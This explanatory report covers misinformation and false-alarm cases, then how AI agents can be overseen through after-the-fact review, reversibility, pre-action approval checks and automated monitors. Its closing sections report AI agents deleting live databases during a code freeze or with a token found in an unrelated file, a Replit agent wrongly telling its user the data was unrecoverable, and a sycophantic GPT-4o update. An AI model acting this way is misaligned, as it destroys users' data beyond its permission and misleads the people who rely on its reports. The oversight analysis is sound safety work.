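The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) gave social media a larger role, concluding that online activity had played "a key part" in driving the violence. It reported 155 million impressions on X for false or unfounded claims about the attacker between 29 July and 9 August. This is good evidence of a large audience, but it includes repeat views and views from after the denial. The committee also cited a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the false name, about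 25 times the population of Britain. That figure adds up the followers of accounts and pages that mentioned the name, so it is very weak evidence of how many people saw it.

The platforms reacted unevenly. TikTok removed the false name from its suggested searches on the evening it appeared and from its search results the next day. Meta activated its crisis protocol on 5 August, a week after the murders and a day after the attack near Rotherham. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a visible Community Note on only about one in a thousand posts from five prominent accounts that had spread misleading or hateful material. Many of those posts expressed opinions, which notes are not meant to correct, but readers probably still saw notes only rarely.

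### Hurricanes, wars and AI-made video

Community Notes were also slow and scarce after Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the south-eastern United States in autumn 2024. De la Fuente and colleagues selected 50 widely shared posts that made false or harmful claims about the storms and had more than 111 million views in total. Only 10% of the posts received a visible note, and the median delay was 46 hours, about three times the median they found for noted posts in general.

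The 46-hour figure comes from only about five notes, so it could have been much higher or lower in another sample. The low coverage is stronger evidence. A shortage of writers explains only part of it, because half of the other posts had at least one proposed note that never received enough helpful ratings. A note did appear on a claim that Milton was a "manufactured weather event", but the influencer who posted the claim asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against the note. It disappeared after a surge of unhelpful ratings within an hour.

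How much a two-day delay matters depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to leave before a hurricane may have less than two days, so a correction after 46 hours can come after the roads have flooded. Survivors normally have weeks to apply for federal aid. If they wrongly heard that accepting aid means losing their house, a correction two days later can still change their decision. False claims that make people threaten relief workers fall between these two cases, because the danger can last as long as the workers are there.

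AI-generated video gives officials more claims to check. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, fabricated footage of the storm spread so widely that the government urged people to rely on official channels. A fake video of a shark in a hotel swimming pool is mostly a distraction, but the same tools can mislead people about which roads are flooded. A rescue team that goes to a false emergency is unavailable for a real one, even if it doubted the report.

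Similar material spreads in wars. During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most viewed fake videos had over 100 million views between them. A month earlier, while India and Pakistan were fighting, a fabricated video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets reported it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research group, examined 437 false or misleading posts on X from that conflict and found Community Notes on only 73.

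High view counts don't show that any commander or civilian acted on these videos. Military staff can check what happened with radar, aircraft and their own units, so they depend on social media much less than the public does. Official sources can also be wrong. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US energy secretary's account published the false claim about a naval escort in the Strait of Hormuz, so a reader who followed the usual advice to trust official accounts would have been misled.

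### The hacked news agency in Qatar

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, hackers put fabricated remarks by Qatar's ruler, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, on the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency. He appeared to speak warmly of Iran and the Palestinian group Hamas, both sensitive subjects for Qatar's neighbours. Qatar announced within hours that the agency had been hacked, but Saudi and Emirati broadcasters kept reporting the remarks.

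On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties with Qatar and closed their borders or airspace to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021. The denial had come about 12 days before the blockade began, so the four governments had ample time to check whether the remarks were real.

The fake was probably more of a pretext than a cause. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain had already withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar for several months in 2014 over similar complaints. In June 2017, the four governments demanded that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera, reduce its ties with Iran and shut a Turkish military base. Proving that hackers had written the remarks would not have met any of these demands.

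In July 2017 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials believed the Emirates had arranged the hack. The Emirati government denied it. If the report was right, at least one of the governments imposing the blockade knew from the beginning that the quotations were false, and would have learned nothing new from a faster denial. The fake might still have affected the timing of the blockade or made it easier to justify at home. But President Trump had also visited Saudi Arabia a few days before the hack, and the visit may have encouraged its leaders to act, so the fact that the blockade followed the hack is by itself weak evidence that the fake mattered.

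### Nuclear warnings

No known fabrication has caused the use of a nuclear weapon. The case for worrying about one rests on arguments about how leaders would behave and on a few false alarms that people caught in time. The risk deserves attention because leaders would have little time to decide and the harm would be extreme.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, less time than Hawaii took to correct its false missile alert. A missile from a nearby submarine could take less than 15. Before the president can decide how to respond, satellites have to detect the launch, officers have to assess the data, and somebody has to reach the president and explain the options. By common estimates, the president would then have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch American missiles before the incoming ones arrive.

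This deadline is partly a choice. A government has much more time if it is willing to wait until a nuclear explosion confirms the attack, provided that enough of its weapons and commanders would survive. The United States keeps missiles on submarines largely so that they would survive an attack. The deadline comes from the option to launch land-based missiles on warning, before they can be destroyed, which makes a false warning far more dangerous.

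On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian organisation that watches for attacks, showed many Soviet missiles approaching. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. American and Canadian fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

Officers caught the error in about six minutes by checking the raw data from the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. They could do this because the sensors were already running, the officers had direct access to them, and the fault was in a computer downstream of the sensors. They could dismiss the false data without first working out where it came from. NORAD later built a separate test facility so that exercises would not run on the live system, but Hawaii's agency was still using one interface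 for tests and real alerts 38 years later.

A fabricated video would more plausibly make a leader readier to believe a technical false alarm than cause one. It could not have produced the false data of 1979, because missile warning systems do not take their information from social media. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on an ordinary day, and that a warning is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as without one. After a warning on an ordinary day, the chance that the attack is real is only about 0.1%. If a crisis has already raised the chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the same warning raises it to about 50%.

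In interviews collected by Gissing and Avci, 36 people said they had trusted the false missile alert in Hawaii because of existing tensions between the United States and North Korea. In such a crisis, a forged video of a leader announcing an attack might be enough to change how officers interpret an ambiguous radar signal, even if no one faked a missile launch.

In *"Catalytic Nuclear War" in the Age of Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2021), James Johnson argues that a third party, such as a terrorist group, could use deepfakes and other deception to draw two nuclear powers into a conflict. A false video might lead one country to put its forces on alert. The other country would detect this real alert by satellite and might put its own forces on alert in response. If the video were then exposed as fake, each country would still have real evidence that the other's forces were on alert.

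In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear power. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and nothing further happened. The episode is worrying because a senior official in a nuclear-armed state reacted publicly to a crude fake, although a tweet is much less serious than an order to use a weapon.

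The strongest reason for doubt is that a leader considering nuclear use has better evidence than a video and strong reason to look for it. In March 2022, hackers posted a deepfake on a Ukrainian news website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Ukrainian officials had warned about such a fake two weeks earlier, Zelensky quickly published a real video denying it, and there is no sign that soldiers obeyed. However, the fake was poor. A better one might have done more if it had reached a unit without communications, and a forger only has to succeed once. These arguments justify protecting the warning and decision process, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the risk.

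### What safeguards can do

A second source is useful only if it does not repeat the first one's error. Suppose two officers would each wrongly approve one false alert in 100. If their errors are independent, both would approve only one in 10,000, but if they rely on the same faulty screen, the second approval may add almost no protection. Hawaii now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. That rule would probably have prevented the false alert in 2018, because the other officers on duty had heard the word "exercise", but it would not help much against a forgery that convinced everyone on duty.

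The FCC's final recommendations, as reported by WFIT (2018), included having more than one person confirm an alert's wording and running tests in a closed environment. Separate test systems are easier to justify than another layer of approval because they add very little delay in an emergency. At NORAD, a separate system would have kept the test data off the warning screens. It would probably not have prevented the Hawaii alert, because the officer apparently believed the attack was real and meant to send a live warning.

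A retraction message written in advance would have removed most of the delay in Hawaii, and the agency has since created one. A retraction should go out through the same system as the original alert, so that it reaches the same phones and people have less reason to doubt it. But people would also be likely to trust a forged retraction, which could draw them out of their shelters during a real attack, so retractions need authentication as strong as the alert's.

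Prepared messages work less well when nobody can predict which facts will be in dispute. After Southport, the police needed an agreed rule about what they could publish more than a template. Kennedy told Parliament that the existing protocol with the media was 19 years old and predated much of today's social media. Police guidance issued in August 2025 encourages forces to consider releasing a suspect's nationality and ethnicity in serious cases, but only after the suspect is charged. In Southport, that would have been the day after the attack on the mosque. *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, from the national police inspectorate HMICFRS, also found that forces needed to be better prepared for the risks of online content.

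Fast official channels have to reach the people who make the decision. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and briefly took it for a possible American missile. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose staff activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear response. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The alarm ended only when the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia.

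Each extra check also delays true warnings. If confirming a missile alert takes one minute and the missile arrives in 12 to 15, people lose about 7% or 8% of their time to find shelter. That delay seems reasonable to prevent another false alarm like Hawaii's, if a second officer is always available. If finding one takes five minutes in the middle of the night, the check could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

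False alarms can also lead to deaths if they cause people to ignore later warnings, although the evidence is mixed. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false tornado warnings. Dow and Cutter, who studied people in the path of two hurricanes in 1996, found that an earlier needless evacuation had little influence on whether they left again. People may be more forgiving when they understand why a warning was wrong, and a change in a hurricane's course is easier to understand than an official's mistake in selecting a menu item.

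Some dangers leave no time for a human check. Earthquake warning systems detect the first, weaker waves and alert people seconds before the strong shaking arrives. Waiting for a second officer to confirm the alert would make it useless, so designers have to rely on agreement among several sensors, accept that some alerts will be wrong, and cancel those as quickly as they can.

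## When catching AI errors afterwards is enough in theory

AI agents often work too fast for anyone to check each step. Under after-the-fact oversight, people or other AI systems later review a sample of an agent's logged actions. If they find an error, developers can restrict what the model can do or retrain it to avoid that error. They can also attempt a rollback, returning a system, record or model to its state before the error.

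Catching an AI agent's errors afterwards is enough only if the agent can do little lasting harm before the review. Finding an error does not undo its effects, just as denying a false report does not reverse the trades people made because of it.

### The low-stakes assumption

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) described a setting in which correcting errors as they appear is enough. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm, so that the AI's behaviour matters only on average over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

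In a low-stakes setting, developers don't have to foresee every situation where the AI might go wrong. When circumstances change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but developers can train it on the new cases until it adapts. If each bad decision does little harm, the total harm during that time is small too.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make to the final outcome, assuming that the AI makes all later decisions well. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the AI on what it did. The most damage it can do before retraining is then about ρk. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with an AI that always does what people want, below a constant times

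ρk√T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

The argument for this starts with an imaginary AI that makes every decision well, then replaces its decisions with the real AI's, one at a time, beginning with the first. Each replacement changes the outcome by at most ρ, and the changes add up to the total loss. Training therefore only has to reduce a long series of small, separate mistakes. But ρ includes every lasting consequence of a decision. If an agent can delete the only copy of a company's records, ρ is so large that the limit on total loss is useless.

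The argument also requires that reviewers can tell good decisions from bad ones and that the AI cannot corrupt its own training or seize control before developers retrain it. Even then, the mathematical guarantee covers only "convex" problems, which are simpler than training a neural network. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but has no proof.

A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. AI could still do great damage there "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people did not understand what each piece was doing. Faster review would not help, because they would see nothing wrong with the harmful decisions.

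Christiano offers no comparable solution for high-stakes decisions. He divides the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and says he does not quite know how to formulate the second part. He hopes work on the first part will help with the second, since training an AI to avoid catastrophes also requires a good definition of what the AI should do.

### What a bound on regret guarantees

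The formula ρk√T is a limit on regret, which is the total reward the best policy would have earned minus the total the AI earned. Suppose a wrong decision costs at most £1 and a learning method keeps regret below √T pounds over T decisions. After 10,000 decisions the AI has lost at most £100, or 1p per decision. After a million it has lost at most £1,000, or 0.1p per decision.

If a wrong decision can cost £10 million, the same guarantee allows a loss of £10 billion over a million decisions. The average loss per decision still falls as T grows, but almost any company would be bankrupt long before that average reached an acceptable level. A guarantee about average harm is therefore useful only if the cost of each error is capped at a fairly small amount.

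Some definitions of regret also ignore disasters completely, because they compare the AI only with the best policy starting from its current situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has permanently ruined its prospects counts as successful by that standard, since no policy could do better from there.

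*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how much late feedback increases regret. In one of its examples, a program has to choose advertisements for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked. The key quantity in the results is the largest number of decisions awaiting feedback at any time. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour and gets feedback after 24 hours has about 24,000 such decisions. If the agent becomes ten times faster and feedback still takes 24 hours, it has about 240,000.

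The effect of delay also depends on how outcomes arise. Delay adds a penalty to the regret in "stochastic" problems, where outcomes follow a fixed random pattern, but multiplies the regret in "adversarial" problems, where outcomes can change in any way. The table applies their formulas to the agent above over one year, or 8.76 million actions. It assumes that the agent chooses between two options, that a wrong choice costs at most £1, and that regret without delay is at most √T pounds. The figures are rough because they leave out constant factors.

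| Feedback | Most the agent can lose in a year | Loss per action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | £2,960 | 0.03p |
| After 24 hours, stochastic | £27,000 | 0.3p |
| After 24 hours, adversarial | £460,000 | 5p |

The method for adversarial problems runs a separate copy of the learning program for each decision awaiting feedback. With 24,000 copies, each makes about one decision a day and learns only from its own 365 decisions that year. In a stochastic problem, feedback about an option is equally informative whenever it arrives, so the delay adds only the mistakes the agent makes while waiting. Joulani and colleagues believe this difference between the two kinds of problem is real, but they could not prove in every case that no better method exists.

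Christiano's formula is much looser. For the same agent, ρk√T is about £71 million, although the agent would lose only £8.76 million if it got every decision wrong. At this rate of decisions, the formula would take about 66 years to become informative. The tighter results give a useful limit within a year, so this doesn't seriously undermine the low-stakes idea. But those results assume that every action eventually gets feedback, whereas reviewers usually see only a sample.

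### One agent, two kinds of loss

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the agent's actions is harmful because of a fault that developers can remove completely once they know about it. The first harmful action then comes after ten hours on average. If reviewers check every action 24 hours after it happens, another 2.4 harmful actions follow on average before they find the first. If each of these 3.4 actions costs the company £50 and it recovers 80% of that, the fault costs it £34 on average.

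Checking a random 1% of actions costs much less but takes far longer to find the fault. On average, the agent takes 100 harmful actions over about six weeks before one is checked. The company still loses only about £1,000, which may be less than a full review would have cost.

Now suppose that one harmful action in 100 causes an unrecoverable loss of £10 million, while the other 99 cost £50 as before.

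| Review | Average number of harmful actions before the fix | Cost if all losses are small | Chance of an unrecoverable loss before the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action, immediately afterwards | 1 | £10 | 1% |
| Every action, after 24 hours | 3.4 | £34 | 3.3% |
| A random 1%, after 24 hours | 102 | About £1,000 | 51% |

A cheap sample was adequate for small losses, but here it has about an even chance of missing the fault until after the disaster. Full review after 24 hours is far better, but the average loss is still over £300,000. Even instant review leaves a 1% risk, because the first harmful action may be the unrecoverable one.

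Review reduces the risk here only because most of the harmful actions are minor and reveal the same fault that causes the unrecoverable ones. If all of them were unrecoverable, reviewers would have no warning before the first disaster and could at most prevent a second.

### Learning when some errors are permanent

An agent that learns only by trying things cannot avoid this problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and either could be the one that leaves it with low reward forever.

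Most theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. It considers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. It also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get almost the highest possible reward forever.

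They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning it permanently loses the ability to get itself destroyed. An agent that stops trying a course of action can never rule out that one more attempt would have led to heaven, so to keep its guarantee, it has to keep trying everything, including dangerous things. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

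The result covers only agents with a very strong guarantee, that they will become optimal in every possible world. Nobody requires this of an ordinary AI agent, so the result doesn't imply that such an agent will destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that an ideal agent that weighs the risks of exploring may sensibly stop exploring. But the result does undermine the hope that a learning system will become safe if it gathers enough experience.

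Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. But Mentee has to weigh every environment a computer could simulate, which no real machine can do, and the mentor's actual behaviour has to be among the possibilities it considers from the start. Someone also has to find a mentor who does not explore recklessly.

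Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied a more practical version in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the agent's score is its probability of avoiding catastrophe. They multiplied the scores instead of adding them because the agent has to survive every round. An agent that is 99.99% safe in each round has an excellent average score but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

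Their first result is that an agent that asks for help in a share of rounds approaching zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small groups, each with its own right answer, so that help with one group reveals nothing about the others. The agent has to guess in most groups, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

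Their second result is positive but needs more assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and the agent must know what kinds of pattern are possible. The mentor's choice in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations, an assumption they call "local generalization". The agent then mostly follows an ordinary learning method but asks for help when a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. As the number of rounds grows, its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both fall to zero.

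The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If a single number describes each situation, the formulas behind the guarantee give an extra risk of about 1% over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the agent asks for help in 10% of rounds. With ten numbers, the extra risk is about 52% and the agent asks in 72% of rounds. These are worst-case limits and real performance could be much better, but ten numbers is very few for describing a software agent's situation. Similarity is also hard to measure. If two commands differ by one word, one might delete a test database and the other the real one.

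Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn a high reward and whose actions can permanently change what happens next. Their measure of regret compares the agent's performance with the mentor's from the same starting point, so actions that ruin the agent's prospects count against it. They proved that average regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero, again assuming local generalization.

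In these last two results, the mentor answers before the agent acts, so the results apply to asking permission in unfamiliar situations, not to reviewing actions later. They support after-the-fact oversight only for situations similar to ones the mentor has already dealt with.

### Making actions reversible

Developers can bring an agent closer to a low-stakes setting by making its actions easier to undo. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. Their software therefore lets a language model act, shows the user the outcome, and offers a way to undo it. For example, the software could save a copy of an email before deleting it.

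For actions that nobody can undo, they proposed "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance how much harm the agent can do. A user might let the agent read email but not send any, or let it order a pizza and accept the risk of a wrong address, but give it no access to a bank account. In Christiano's terms, this lowers ρ. It also makes the agent less useful, since an agent that can't send email can't answer it.

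*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring the previous state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. The person or program responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup can therefore restore a deleted file, but it cannot make a leaked file secret again.

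Their experiments also show why the timing of an undo matters. When somebody else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved version erased that person's work. Merging the versions kept the later work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person still had to resolve overlapping edits. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work people build on it, so the share of the loss they can recover probably falls.

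Estimates of how many actions are irreversible vary widely. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use and put 21.5% in the least recoverable class. These are draft labels made with AI assistance, and one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them and agreed with only 75. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, examined about a million actions by agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, often without seeing whether they had real effects. The two figures are compatible, because agents may rarely use the riskiest tools. At 1,000 actions an hour, 0.8% would still be 192 irreversible actions a day.

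Few systems offer any way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms that reverse effects outside the agent were rarer still. Resetting the agent itself is much easier. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always delete information from an agent's working memory, but can only partly reverse what it has done to the world. For example, if they delete an agent's memory of sending an email, the recipient still has the email.

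Databases handle a similar problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. Suppose an agent is booking a holiday. It reserves a hotel, a flight and a car immediately, because it can cancel them, but the software holds back the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight reservation fails, the software cancels the other reservations and discards the email. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar design that holds back external effects until the whole task has passed its checks.

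In a test with simulated customer service tasks where each step had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly, while most alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. A simpler method, which returns to a saved checkpoint and tries again, completed 53%. Atomix had a clearer advantage with irreversible actions. In another test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have been sent and released all 500 that should have.

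Those results depend on developers correctly labelling which actions are irreversible. Outsiders can also see a reservation and act on it before the software cancels it. And a transaction can succeed even when the request was a mistake. If an agent books the wrong week, every step works and the email goes out. Developers can add a check that the booking makes sense, but Atomix does not supply one.

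### Checking before the action

A check before action is a test or approval that an action must pass before it takes effect. Unlike a later review, it can prevent even the first unrecoverable error. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents work together, applies such checks selectively. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before an action labeled "always", such as uploading a file, but not before one labeled "never", such as scrolling a page. For actions labeled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

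If a person needs two minutes per approval, checking all 1,000 actions an hour would take more than 33 people working continuously. Checking only the 0.8% that appear irreversible would take one person 16 minutes an hour. But a selective rule doesn't protect against the dangerous actions it overlooks. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which hidden instructions had tricked an agent. A rule that required approval only for actions that change something would have stopped 18 of 29 attacks. Their own rule also covered actions that could send out data the agent had already read, including opening web pages, and would have stopped all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their rule required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the narrower rule.

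People also get worse at checking as requests accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that requests 500 approvals a day can be less safe than one that requests five, because a tired reviewer approves almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

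Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the gap is very large. Even an agent that asks only about its eight irreversible actions an hour will reach 50 requests in a little over six hours.

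Automated checks don't get tired, but stricter ones raise more false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a fast first filter alone and for the full check, in which a slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. The last two columns apply these rates to the example agent, which takes 24,000 actions a day, 2.4 of them harmful.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | False alarms per day | Harmful actions blocked per day |
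| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | About 2,040 | 2.2 |
| Full check | 0.4% | 17% | About 96 | 2.0 |

The full check is probably the better choice for small losses, because it blocks nearly as many harmful actions with far fewer interruptions. After a false alarm in Anthropic's system, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, using another way to do the task. But if a miss could cost £10 million, even 2,000 false alarms a day might be worth it. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true difference between them could be much larger or smaller.

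Neither check removes the risk. If the full check misses unrecoverable actions as often as other harmful ones, the chance that the agent's first harmful action causes an unrecoverable loss falls from 1% to 0.17%. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

Combining a check with later review can reduce the danger further. When the check blocks a harmful action, developers can study the attempt and fix the fault without the harm occurring, but only if someone reads the log before the agent tries a harmful action that the check misses.

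## What AI failures show about late detection

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital had nearly 90 minutes' warning of a software fault that would cost it more than $460 million, but nobody acted on the warning. The regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes that morning in detail. Like an AI agent, Knight's software acted by itself, far faster than people could follow, although it was not AI.

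In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician had missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function that split a large order into many small ones. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function, so certain customer orders now activated it. The function was supposed to stop once the large order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending small orders indefinitely.

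From about 8:01, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after trading opened at 9:30, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool displayed trades only after they had happened. Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but the tool gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too.

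The loss averaged a little over $10 million per minute of faulty trading. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting the whole system after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. That would also have interrupted genuine orders in a system that handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, but the interruption would almost certainly have cost much less than the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

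### Two faulty chatbot updates

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

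Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. That trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that flatters people can be expected to do well on those. The update had also added the same kind of ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thinks made it more agreeable. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, and has since added one.

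ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a very large number of people probably received answers from the faulty version. Nobody knows how many acted on them. If someone resigned from a job because the chatbot had praised the idea, OpenAI's return to the older model did not undo the resignation.

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts publicly on X, so its errors were much easier to see. In July 2025 it published antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI said in a statement, included in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, so the shutdown came at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI later removed the old code.

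xAI credited X's users with helping it to identify the problem quickly. It was still working to delete the posts some three hours after the shutdown, judging by the time on Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Deleting them protected later readers, but not people who had already seen the posts or received copies.

The fault may also have started before 7 July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Both changes could have contributed. If the earlier one did, xAI had at least another day to notice the problem, and the figure of 16 hours is too low.

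### Databases deleted in seconds

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was using the agent to build software. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code freeze", when Lemkin had forbidden any changes.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. LatestLY quotes Lemkin's posts from 18 July describing both the claim and the recovery. The agent may have invented its answer or lacked information about the recovery function. A user who believed it might have given up or overwritten data that was still recoverable. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

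A similar deletion in April 2026 did more harm, although the people affected noticed it almost at once. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it could not log in. It tried to fix the login problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups.

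Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds. Within ten minutes he had publicly alerted the chief executive of Railway, which hosted the database. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

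Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). It had kept separate disaster backups at another site. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. So the outage lasted about two days, although the repair took half an hour. Better knowledge of the available backups could have saved nearly the whole weekend, while better detection could have saved ten minutes at most.

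Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses, and he wrote that Railway gave customers no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway already had a suitable safeguard on its website, where anyone who deleted a volume had 48 hours to undo it, but the direct route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway added one within days.

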